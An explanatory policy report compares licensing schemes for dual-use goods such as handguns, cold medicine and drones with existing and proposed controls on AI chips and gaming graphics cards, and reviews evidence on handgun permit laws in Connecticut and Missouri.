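# Licensing of dual-use consumer goods as a model for licensing AI accelerators

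## AI chips and the ways a government can control a product

A dual-use good is a product with common legitimate uses and at least one seriously harmful use. Governments control many such goods while mostly leaving them on ordinary sale. For example, they license gun buyers, ration cold medicine, register drones, examine radio operators and restrict the sale of some fertilizers. In recent years, policy researchers have asked whether the chips that train artificial intelligence should face similar rules.

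### Accelerators and graphics cards

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built or mainly used for training and running AI models. To train a model, a computer works through a large body of data and, after each portion, adjusts the millions or billions of numbers inside the model so that its outputs improve. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. Much of it can be done at the same time, so an accelerator has thousands of small arithmetic units working in parallel. Running the finished model takes the same sort of arithmetic, but far less of it for any one question.

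Before AI accelerators there were graphics cards, consumer products whose processors compute the picture on a screen. A picture consists of millions of dots that can be calculated separately, so a graphics processor, like an AI accelerator, needs many arithmetic units working in parallel. Around 2010 to 2012, researchers began training AI systems on graphics processors. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) traces the present era of AI to that step. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI accelerators, still calls them GPUs, short for graphics processing units.

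Gaming cards and AI accelerators still overlap in performance. Nvidia rates its RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, at 838 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format common in AI work. For the H100, an accelerator from 2022, Nvidia's product page lists 3,958 trillion. According to a footnote in Nvidia's datasheet, that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip part of the work, and the ordinary rate is half as high, about 1,979 trillion. The gaming card's rated speed is therefore about 42 percent of the H100's. It has 32 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80. The two differ more in how fast they connect to other chips. An H100 exchanges data with neighboring chips at 900 gigabytes a second, about seven times the rate of the standard PCI Express connection that the gaming card uses. Large training runs divide the work among thousands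 of chips that constantly swap results, so slow connections leave fast chips idle while they wait for data.

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, took roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the estimate that Sastry and colleagues use. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

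A more intuitive unit for hardware is the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one H100. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, calculates H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit rate, without sparsity, by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 accelerators, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

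A hypothetical student who buys eight RTX 5090 cards for a project in her apartment has about 3.4 H100-equivalents (8 × 838 ÷ 1,979). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the world's stock of AI accelerators had passed 15 million. The student cannot build a frontier model, meaning one that rivals the most capable of its day, because her cards would need about 47 years to perform 10^25 operations even if they ran day and night at their full rated speed. They would need nearly 160 years at 30 percent of that speed, the utilization that Sastry and colleagues assume for a large training run.

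She could still do some smaller things that matter. AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, which her cards could in principle perform in under six months at full speed. Sastry and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers spent $200 and used a single GPU to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat. Meta had already paid for the expensive initial training and published the model's weights.

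The student's total of 3.4 H100-equivalents is also uncertain. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because a chip's specifications can differ from its real performance. Nvidia lists a second, lower 8-bit rate for the same card, 419 trillion operations per second, for work in which the card keeps its running sums at higher precision. That rate reduces her total to 1.7. A legal threshold, the measured level above which a rule applies, would have to specify which rate to use.

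### Why regulators look at chips

The technical inputs to an AI model are data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone who has a copy of a dataset or an algorithm can copy it again at almost no cost, and withdrawing the original doesn't remove the copies. A chip is a physical object that only one person can use at a time, and whoever holds it can cut everyone else off by unplugging it. Sastry and colleagues base their case for regulating computing power on this difference, and add that officials can count chips, measure them and find large concentrations of them. A data center of the kind that trained GPT-4 probably has a power capacity above 100 megawatts, and by one estimate they cite, only about 140 data centers of that size existed in 2023. The student's eight cards draw 4.6 kilowatts at full load, which is a lot for an apartment but can't be seen from outside.

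Very few firms make AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Nvidia accounts for about half of the roughly 20 million AI accelerators that the five largest designers had shipped by late 2025, and for over 66 percent of the computing capacity in use. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all the leading-edge chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the special memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. A government that wants to know where accelerators go can therefore begin with a handful of companies.

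Hardware controls may not remain practicable. Ansari argues that the period in which concentrated manufacturing makes them practicable is already narrowing, while some of the technical mechanisms they would need are years from ready. Sastry and colleagues note that the controls could also weaken because each year better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given level of ability, and a dollar buys more operations.

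The argument from concentration also does not apply neatly to the student with eight gaming cards. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end data-center chips, which they estimate made up less than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. They recommend excluding consumer hardware from most controls, though they concede that nothing fundamental prevents someone from linking many gaming cards together for training, at some loss of performance. Most published proposals likewise put duties on makers, sellers and large owners, and none on a person with one gaming card. The student is a useful test case because she is near the limit of what any of these proposals would cover.

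### Five instruments and one buyer

Legal controls on a product differ in what they attach to: a person, an object, a transaction, a purpose or a place.

A license is permission that a person must obtain before she may buy, own or use something, and officials can refuse or revoke it. The student would have to apply to an agency, prove who she is and wait for a decision before she went to the shop. American states that issue firearm permits do so only after a background check, and some also require safety training, a test of knowledge and performance, or periodic renewal, according to County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws*. Once the student had her license, the agency would know that she was an approved buyer, but not whether she had bought eight cards or none, unless it learned the number through some other rule.

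A government can also license a purchase for a particular purpose. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), an American study of chemicals that bomb-makers can buy in shops, describes a license to purchase that could include "verification of need" alongside the background check. The student would then have to explain why she wants eight cards, and an official would have to judge whether a thesis project is reason enough. Checking afterwards how she uses them is harder, because the same cards can render a film or train a model. Sastry and colleagues observe that a chip handles only a stream of very low-level instructions, and that it is not always possible to tell from these what the work is for.

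Registration is an official record of who holds a particular item, and it need not involve anyone's permission. The student would send in eight serial numbers with her name and address, and nobody could turn her down. For as long as she had the cards, she would have to report selling one, throwing a broken one away or moving house, so that the record stayed accurate. In practice, legislators combine these instruments. Giffords' *Licensing of Gun Owners Purchasers*, a summary by an American gun-control group, lists "registration laws that impose licensing requirements" among its types of state licensing law.

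A purchase limit caps how much one buyer may acquire in a given period, so it applies to the transaction. With a cap of two cards a month, the student would need four months to buy eight, regardless of who she is or what she plans to do with them. The limit also depends on someone tracking purchases across shops, since otherwise she could buy two cards at each of four shops in one afternoon.

That is done through seller's record-keeping, which also applies to the transaction but puts the duty on the shop. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, sellers of certain cold medicines must record the product, the quantity, the buyer's name and address, and the date and time of sale. A single package containing no more than 60 milligrams of the active ingredient is exempt. Under such a rule, the student would show identification, sign for her cards and take them home.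 An official might look at the entry later, depending on what else happened. The National Academies also call a signed list of purchases a "registry", which is confusing because such a list shows only who bought an item, and an up-to-date register of holders is needed to show who has it now.

Facility inspection applies to places. Officials may enter premises where people make, store or use more than a set quantity of a product, and compare what they find with what the operator has declared. Such rules usually don't cover people who hold small amounts. The National Academies found that in 2018 the US Department of Homeland Security had authority over exploding-target kits, which shooters mix at home from an oxidizer and aluminum powder, only at facilities that held more than a set amount. For computing, a 2023 US executive order required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20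 operations a second with fast networking between the chips; Ansari notes that a later order revoked it in January 2025. The computing power in the student's apartment is below that threshold by a factor of about 15,000. A legislature could cover her only by setting the threshold so low that inspectors would spend their time in private homes.

All of these instruments apply to someone who takes possession of hardware or runs a building full of it, but the student could rent instead. Most people who need accelerators rent them by the hour from a cloud provider, a company that sells access to its data centers over the internet. At about $5.60 per H100 per hour, the price that Sastry and colleagues used in 2024, capacity equal to her eight cards would cost her about $19 an hour. A license to buy, a serial number or a monthly cap on cards would not affect these rentals, but a rule that made providers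 check their customers' identity would. Such a rule would be a form of seller's record-keeping in which the product never leaves the seller's premises, which has no close parallel in the control of guns or fertilizer.

### The five schemes

US federal law requires no license to own or buy a firearm, but some states require a permit or license, and some governments keep registers of guns. American shops must keep pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that can be made into methamphetamine, behind the counter or in a locked cabinet, check photo identification, and sell each customer no more than 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days, according to the FDA's *Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act* (2017). Owners of drones heavier than about 250 grams must register with the US Federal Aviation Administration, and the drones must generally broadcast their identity and position in flight. Amateur radio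 operators in the United States must pass an examination and hold a license to transmit, but not to buy the equipment. Because ammonium nitrate and other fertilizer ingredients can be used in homemade bombs, European countries have variously banned retail sales of such chemicals, licensed buyers or recorded purchases.

### Compliance and diversion

A compliance rate is the share of the people or items covered by a rule that meet it. For a registration rule, the numerator is usually easy to find, because an agency can count the registrations in its own files. The denominator is the number of people who should have registered, which is harder to find because the agency has no record of those who didn't. Suppose a city orders everyone with eight or more graphics cards to register, and 300 people do. The city can't tell from its files whether 400 people own that many cards, which would make compliance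 75 percent, or 1,200 do, which would make it 25 percent.

Researchers fill the gap with estimates from sales figures, surveys or samples. Sales figures count what firms sold, but owners later resell, export, break or discard some of those products. Even for AI accelerators, which only a few companies make, the totals are uncertain. Epoch AI assembles its counts from company earnings, analysts' estimates and press reports, and makes no explicit allowance for chips that have gone out of service. Most of its figures have a 90 percent confidence interval that spans a factor of about two. If a registry had 10 million entries and the best estimate of accelerators in existence was 20 million, give or take a factor of 1.5, the estimated compliance rate would be 50 percent, with a range of 33 to 75 percent. Epoch's database covers only dedicated accelerators, so it excludes gaming cards.

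Registration rules are easier to evaluate when they apply higher up the supply chain. An agency can list the few designers of leading accelerators and ask each whether it has filed its reports. It could probably also list the largest data centers, but not everyone with a gaming computer. An agency may therefore be able to measure how well one chip registration rule works but not another.

Diversion is the movement of a lawfully made product to a buyer or use that the law forbids. The student would be diverting cards if she sold two of hers to someone legally barred from having them, even though the cards were made and sold to her legally. The shop would still have complied fully with a record-keeping rule. Its logbook would list eight cards under her name, which would at least let an investigator trace them to her.

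For some products, illicit manufacture matters as much as diversion. People can make a working gun at home, without a serial number. Sastry and colleagues consider the equivalent risk for computing, "ghost chips" from an undeclared factory, and think it would be very hard for anyone to build one near the state of the art. If they are right, almost every advanced accelerator that reaches a prohibited user will have started as a legal product of a known company, and the places to look for diversion are the later sales, resales and shipments.

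## What has been proposed for AI chips and graphics cards

Current US licensing rules for AI chips apply when a chip leaves the country or changes hands abroad. A company that buys ten thousand H100s for a data center in Ohio needs no export license, and neither does a student who buys eight gaming cards there. Proposals to cover buyers, data centers and owners inside the country have not taken effect, and most of them would not cover the student either.

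### Export licenses

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, has been tightening its controls on advanced chips since October 2022. The aim, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI. The bureau rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. At its ordinary 8-bit rate, an H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

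Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security by default refused applications to sell such chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that default with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, and for equivalent or weaker chips. An eligible chip must have a TPP below 21,000, about a third above the H100's, and exchange data with its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*.

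The exporter must also show that the sale won't reduce the manufacturing capacity available to American customers and that the Chinese purchaser screens its own customers, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Eases Rules on Exports of Chips to China* (2026), a trade-law summary, adds that shipments of the chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to customers in the United States. The purchaser must run "know your customer" checks to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test every shipment to confirm that the chips are what the application describes.

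That combines a license, a quantity limit, customer checks and an inspection in a single transaction. It has produced little trade lately. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that as of December 2026 the government still permits H200 sales case by case, but Nvidia has stopped making them.

A Chinese company that can't import accelerators can still rent them in another country, just as the student could rent cards to avoid a limit on buying them. A rule in force since November 19, 2026 is meant to close this gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the purpose is to bring controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) An exporter now needs a license if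 it knows its chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 760 H100s or nearly 1,800 RTX 5090 gaming cards. Morrison Foerster notes that the total can span several linked data centers and that the licensing duty continues after the first sale. If an operator in a third country buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese firm above the threshold, the change of use itself requires a license. Operators that were already serving such firms above the threshold must obtain a license within 90 days to continue. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but it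 exempts qualifying companies headquartered in the United States.

Export controls are also the only chip controls that already cover some gaming cards. Since October 2023, the bureau's category for advanced chips, 3A090, has included chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, even if their makers sell them for games. Nvidia's RTX 4090 was over that limit, and the company made a slower version, the RTX 4090 D, for the Chinese market. The RTX 5090 has a TPP of about 6,700, so the student would need a license or an exception under the rules to ship one of her cards to a buyer in Shanghai, but not to keep it in her apartment.

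### Permits for the whole world

The US government has twice drafted a licensing system that would cover nearly every destination. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, sorted countries into tiers and set licensing terms for each. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it.

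In a second, shorter-lived attempt, Commerce officials drafted regulations requiring American permission for virtually all exports of AI accelerators, as Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported on March 6. Larger orders would have faced stricter conditions. Foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give assurances to Washington, according to a document that the Reuters reporter Karen Freifeld described. For 200,000 chips or more, officials considered asking foreign countries to invest in American data centers or give security guarantees. The department withdrew the draft a week after the March 6 report, and an official called all discussion of it preliminary, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

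If either system had lasted, it would have given the government a fairly complete list of large foreign buyers. It would not have recorded who owns chips in the United States, where a registry like those used for guns or drones would have to begin.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would enable exporters to show that a chip is still at the destination recorded on its export license. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*.

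The bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga of Michigan, offered a revised text in June as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would give the Secretary of Commerce 210 days to report on possible methods and a year to issue a final rule. After that, every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism", which could be a visit by auditors, a sworn count by a trusted American company or an electronic check of the chip's location. The Secretary could keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and could require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the information.

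Such a record would be a full registry, but only for chips abroad. The text does not direct the Secretary to apply any requirement to chips in the United States. It does not require kill switches or physical changes to hardware, and it lets the Secretary waive the rules if they burden American competitiveness too heavily.

The text that the U.S. Congress published in May 2025 defined covered chips by export category, including 3A090, so read literally it covered exports of the fastest gaming cards. Huizenga's 2026 text keeps the categories but excludes gaming cards by leaving out any chip "not designed or marketed for use in a data center". It also directs the Secretary to keep revising the definition so that it covers only data-center products.

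In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected that the bill's tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

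The bill is close to becoming law. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* on the move to add it to the defense bill along with two other export measures. On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signaled his support for the package, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, and notes that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century. Until Congress passes this one, negotiators can change the wording, including the part on gaming cards.

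The second measure in the package, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation beyond the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. An earlier House version set two performance thresholds. Exporters would need a license for chips above the lower threshold and could not sell chips above the higher one to countries of concern. Its sponsor, Representative Brian Mast, told colleagues that "this is not about kids playing Halo on their televisions", according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The third measure, the MATCH Act, covers the machines that make chips.

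### Registered buyers: Plan A

Proposals for domestic controls come mostly from people who want to slow or pause AI development. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, published Plan A, which proposes that the United States and China jointly limit AI. Neither government would trust the other's word, so each would need to know where all the AI chips are.

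Scott Alexander sets out the chip rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Factories that make AI chips and customers who buy them would register with the government and submit to inspection, and customers would need further permission to resell the chips. Data centers would also register, and would pass inspection only if they were very secure against cyberattack. Those that train AI models would have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove that they are running the code they say they are. Eventually the chips would carry software that lets either government halt their work.

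In this account, anyone buying an AI chip must register, and Alexander mentions no minimum number of chips. Taken literally, the rule would require a university laboratory to register to buy one H100 but would not cover a person with a room full of gaming cards. His example of a buyer is Google, though, and a workable version would probably need a minimum.

Alexander expects the rules to raise chip prices by perhaps a few percent, in a market where the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30 percent a year. He guesses that they would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to the 95th in regulatory burden. A chip expert he consulted put the starting point at the 20th. These are impressions, and nobody has costed the plan's inspections in detail. He also points out that the Trump administration enacted customer checks, security certifications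 and laboratory tests in January 2026 without any outcry about surveillance. Those are conditions for selling certain chips to China, and an American company buying the same chips for domestic use faces none of them, so they are a weaker precedent for domestic registration than he suggests.

Plan A leaves phones, laptops and gaming computers alone as long as there aren't too many of them. It estimates that training one frontier model would require linking 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, which no government could do in secret. If production grew enough, one actor might gather the same computing power without drawing attention. Governments would therefore adopt a cap-and-trade system, redesign consumer chips so that they can't train AI, or do both if consumer production seemed on course to reach about twice current levels. At present growth rates, production would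 reach that level in the mid-2030s, though an AI-driven economic boom could bring it forward.

In a cap-and-trade system, a government fixes a total quantity and issues permits that firms can trade. The cap would cover consumer chips that can train AI, and could exempt chips redesigned so that they can't. Buyers would pay a higher price, which Astral Codex Ten likens to a tax, but would not have to apply for anything. This is the only proposal that would control consumer hardware by limiting the total amount, and the government would not learn who owns it.

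Plan A might affect the student's software sooner than her hardware. After 2030 the United States and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run at home. She could keep her cards and any models she had already downloaded, and nobody would search her computer for them. Even in the plan's own scenario, governments don't take up the idea before 2028 or 2029.

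### A line at sixteen chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., November 2025) went further, with a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt AI development at roughly its present level, perhaps for decades. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone.

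The treaty would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Officials would have to approve and monitor runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. Some published models already exceed the upper limit. The draft cites estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better algorithms allow the same amount of computation to produce a more capable model each year.

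To enforce limits on training, the coalition has to know where the hardware is. Governments would find existing AI chips through sales records, mandatory reports, electricity data, intelligence work, surprise inspections and whistleblowers, then gather them into monitored facilities. They would track new chips from the factory.

The duty to declare chips would begin above 16 H100-equivalents. In 2025 that much hardware cost about $500,000, or some $31,000 a chip, and almost no hobbyist would spend that total. Below that threshold, governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, so a seller might keep records of small orders but an owner would have nothing to file. The largest clusters would have to be registered on the first day and clusters of 16 chips by the second year, while single chips would be exempt.

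The treaty's supporters fear extinction, but they would let AI chips in clusters smaller than 16 go unregistered because the treaty aims to prevent frontier development, which takes thousands of chips. Scher and colleagues argue that this scale, along with the chips' expense and specialization, makes verification practical. On that view, a government that has found every cluster of 16 or more has found everything large enough to matter, and looking for the remaining chips would add a lot of searching and very little safety. If the danger begins in the thousands, 16 is a cautious threshold. It leaves room for some undeclared clusters to escape notice, and for algorithms to improve, before the undetected total becomes dangerous.

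The threshold fits less well with the treaty's own limits on training. The student's eight cards, at 3.4 H100-equivalents, are far below 16, yet in about two months at ordinary efficiency they could perform 10^22 operations, the limit above which she would need approval. If she exceeded it without approval, she would be breaking the treaty with hardware that nobody was required to know about. The $500,000 figure is also based on data-center chips. It would take 38 RTX 5090s to pass 16 H100-equivalents, and at their launch price of $1,999 they would cost about $76,000. A treaty body would count them only if it treated gaming cards as AI chips.

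Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. They also accept that it would mean giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, risking leaks of sensitive information through inspections and creating some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, but they think the alternative is worse.

### Owners who would have to report

The proposal that comes closest to covering individuals predates all of these. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill, a draft for legislators to adopt, that would have required owners to report their chips to the government, as a gun registry requires of gun owners. Under later proposals, manufacturers, exporters or large facilities make the reports. Whether the bill would have covered someone with a gaming card depended entirely on how it defined a reportable chip.

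In the same year, Convergence Analysis, a research group, proposed a national registry of AI chips. American companies still had to report large computing clusters under the 2023 executive order, and a registry seemed a natural next step. The order's repeal in January 2025 removed the reporting requirement that the registry would have built on. Since then, the idea has persisted mainly in export policy, where the Chip Security Act would create a list of chips abroad, and in plans for international agreements.

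### Why the proposals spare gaming cards

One argument for exempting consumer hardware is that gaming cards have slow connections and little memory, which makes them much less useful for frontier training than their combined performance ratings imply. According to Astral Codex Ten, the largest successful "decentralized" run, with hardware spread over many sites, has reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale, and it used dedicated AI chips. Anyone who tried to compensate by using more gaming cards would need so many that the purchases or the electricity use would reveal the project.

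Scher and colleagues argued in 2025 that frontier work takes thousands of costly, specialized chips, which supports the exemption on enforcement grounds. A few hundred companies can file reports and receive inspectors, but no agency could check that tens of millions of gamers had complied, and the effort would turn up almost nothing that bears on frontier AI. A measure that made teenagers register their computers would also lose support that its sponsors need for the parts aimed at data centers. Mast's remark about Halo was a promise to voters as well as a description of his bill.

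These arguments are strong when the danger is someone training a frontier model in secret, but much weaker for harms that take little computing power. The researchers who stripped the safety training from Llama 2 Chat needed one GPU and $200, so a rule that starts at 16 H100s or covers only data centers would not have applied to them. Registering gaming cards wouldn't have stopped them either, since a registry records who owns a card, not how it is used. Controls on the release of models, such as Plan A's limit on open weights, are more promising for such cases.

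Huizenga's amendment bases its exemption on what the maker designed or marketed the chip for, whereas export category 3A090 has a performance threshold that covers a gaming card above 4,800 TPP however it is marketed. A marketing test reliably spares gamers, but it depends on the seller's description, and a buyer can still fill a warehouse with cards sold for games and train models on them. A performance test is harder to get around, but it will cover more ordinary products as gaming cards improve unless the threshold keeps rising.

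### Duties under each rule or proposal

| Rule or proposal | Status in early December 2026 | Who must register, report or hold a license | Threshold | Owner of one gaming card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules | In force | Exporters, and anyone who resells or transfers covered chips abroad | Chips in the advanced category; for data centers serving China-based firms, 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) | Nothing at home; a license or an exception to send a top-end card to China |
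| Draft worldwide permit rule | Withdrawn in March 2026 | Exporters, with promises from foreign governments for large orders | Virtually all exports of AI accelerators | Nothing at home |
| AI Overwatch Act | Pending in the defense bill | Exporters | Performance limits, with a ban on Blackwell-class sales to China | Nothing |
| Chip Security Act | Pending in the defense bill | Exporters and others in the supply chain for chips sent abroad | Any exported chip designed or marketed for data centers | Nothing |
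| Plan A | Proposal, July 2026 | Chip factories, buyers of AI chips and data centers | AI chips in any number; consumer chips only if production nears twice current levels | Nothing now; possibly a higher price for a new card later |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty | Proposal, November 2025 | Holders of chip clusters | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Nothing to register |
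| Center for AI Policy's model bill | Proposal, 2024 | Owners of covered chips | The bill's definition of a covered chip | A report, if the card met the definition |

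## Licensing the person: firearm permits and amateur radio

None of the main chip proposals would require private owners to qualify before buying a graphics card, though governments do require buyers or users of some other products to qualify. Several American states require a permit to buy a handgun, which involves a police background check. Anyone who wants to operate an amateur radio station in the United States must first pass an exam to get a license, but the license does not affect what equipment they may own.

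### How a handgun permit works

Federal law requires gun dealers to run a background check on the buyer at the time of sale. The buyer fills in a form, the dealer sends the details to the FBI, and an answer usually comes back within minutes. If the FBI hasn't finished after three business days, the dealer may complete the sale. Federal law doesn't require a check when a private person sells a gun from his own collection.

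*Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws* (Doucette, Meyerson and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps that a state permit-to-purchase law adds to buying a handgun. The buyer applies to the state or local police before going to any seller, and often gives fingerprints. The police then search local, state and federal records. In Maryland they have 30 days to do this, and the buyer must also take a four-hour safety course. The buyer then shows the permit to the seller, whether a shop or a neighbor.

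A permit lasts for a fixed term, ten years in Maryland and five in Connecticut, after which the holder must apply again. The police can revoke it sooner, for example after a felony conviction. Revocation blocks new purchases, but the holder keeps the guns she already has unless another rule makes her give them up. That gap seems to matter. *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals* (Napoletano 2026) summarizes the latest review by RAND, an American research organization. In that review, the evidence that barring people under domestic violence restraining orders from having guns prevents killings is stronger where the law also requires them to surrender the guns they own.

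Doucette and colleagues counted eight states with permit laws in 2024, plus the District of Columbia, while Michigan was restoring a law it had partly repealed. Iowa and North Carolina had recently dropped theirs. Oregon voters approved a permit law in 2022, but legal challenges had kept it from taking effect.

### Connecticut and Missouri

Connecticut began requiring handgun permits in October 1995. Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues (2015), in *Association between Connecticut's permit-to-purchase handgun law and homicides*, used the synthetic control method to estimate what the state's homicide rate would have been without the law. They compared Connecticut with a weighted average of states that had no such law, choosing the weights so that the average tracked Connecticut's homicide rate before 1995. Over the first ten years, Connecticut's gun homicide rate was 40 percent below the estimate.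 Homicides by other means showed no similar drop, as one would expect if the permits, rather than a general decline in violence, were responsible.

The result depends heavily on which states make up the synthetic Connecticut. VerBruggen (2015), in *Did a Connecticut Gun Law Work?*, objected that it was mostly Rhode Island, which had an odd spike in crime, so part of the gap may reflect that spike. The statistician Andrew Gelman also thought the estimate too high. Gelman (2015), in *Michael LaCour in 20 years*, saw merit in another critic's point about neighboring New York City, where homicides fell from 1,177 in 1995 to 539 in 2005. A fall that large could have reduced homicides in Connecticut too, regardless of its gun laws.

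Other estimates are smaller. Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues (2022), in *Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy*, note that a simpler before-and-after comparison with unweighted states showed a smaller reduction. In a briefing for journalists, Webster (2022) cited a reduction of 28 percent over 22 years, from a 2020 study by McCourt and colleagues. None of the 32 comparison states had a larger decline relative to its own synthetic control.

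From 1921, Missouri required handgun buyers to get a permit from their local sheriff. The state repealed the requirement on August 28, 2007. In 2014, Daniel Webster of Johns Hopkins University and two colleagues compared Missouri with its eight neighboring states, using data through 2010, and found that the repeal was associated with a 22 percent rise in gun homicides.

Hasegawa, Webster and Small (2019), in *Bracketing in the Comparative Interrupted Time-Series Design to Address Concerns about History*, extended the data to 2016 and addressed a weakness in that comparison. Missouri had a higher gun homicide rate than its neighbors as a whole, and the repeal came just before the Great Recession, which may have affected more violent states differently from less violent ones. They therefore split the neighbors into states that started with higher rates than Missouri (Arkansas, Illinois and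 Tennessee) and states that started with lower rates (Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Nebraska and Oklahoma). The rates below are gun homicides per 100,000 people per year.

| | 1999–2007 | 2008–2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missouri | 4.7 | 6.1 | +1.4 |
| Neighbors that started higher | 5.2 | 5.3 | +0.1 |
| Neighbors that started lower | 2.7 | 3.2 | +0.5 |

If Missouri had followed its more violent neighbors, its rate would have risen to 4.8, leaving an increase of 1.3, or 27 percent, unexplained. If it had followed the less violent ones, the rate would have reached 5.2, leaving 0.9, or 17 percent, unexplained. If the recession's effect steadily grew or shrank with a state's underlying level of violence, the effect of the repeal should lie between those two figures. Allowing for chance variation widens the range to between 11 and 35 percent.

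Hasegawa and colleagues also ran a placebo test, treating other states as if they had repealed a permit law on the same day. Of the 38 states they could compare with less violent neighbors, only Oklahoma and Delaware showed a bigger rise than Missouri. The test also helps separate the effect of the repeal from that of Missouri's "Stand Your Ground" law, which expanded the right to use force in self-defense at the same time as the state dropped permits. Sixteen other states adopted such laws within a few years, and only Oklahoma among them had a larger estimate. Unrest in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014 may have weakened policing there, but by 2013 gun homicide had already risen more in Missouri than in either group of neighbors.

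That last point is less certain than it seems. Li, Small and colleagues (2023) compared Missouri with eight states chosen for their economic and legal similarity in *Examining a Hypothesized Causal Chain for the Effects of the 2007 Repeal*. They found an increase of 1.55 gun homicides per 100,000 people through 2019, and an increase of 0.70 for 2008 to 2013, with a confidence interval for the shorter period that just included zero. They had only one year of data from before the repeal.

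Webster's briefing gives a much larger figure for Missouri, 47 percent through 2016, again from McCourt and colleagues. The same analysis linked the repeal to an 18 percent rise in homicides committed without guns. A handgun permit law should have no direct effect on such killings, so other causes of rising violence in Missouri probably account for some of the 47 percent.

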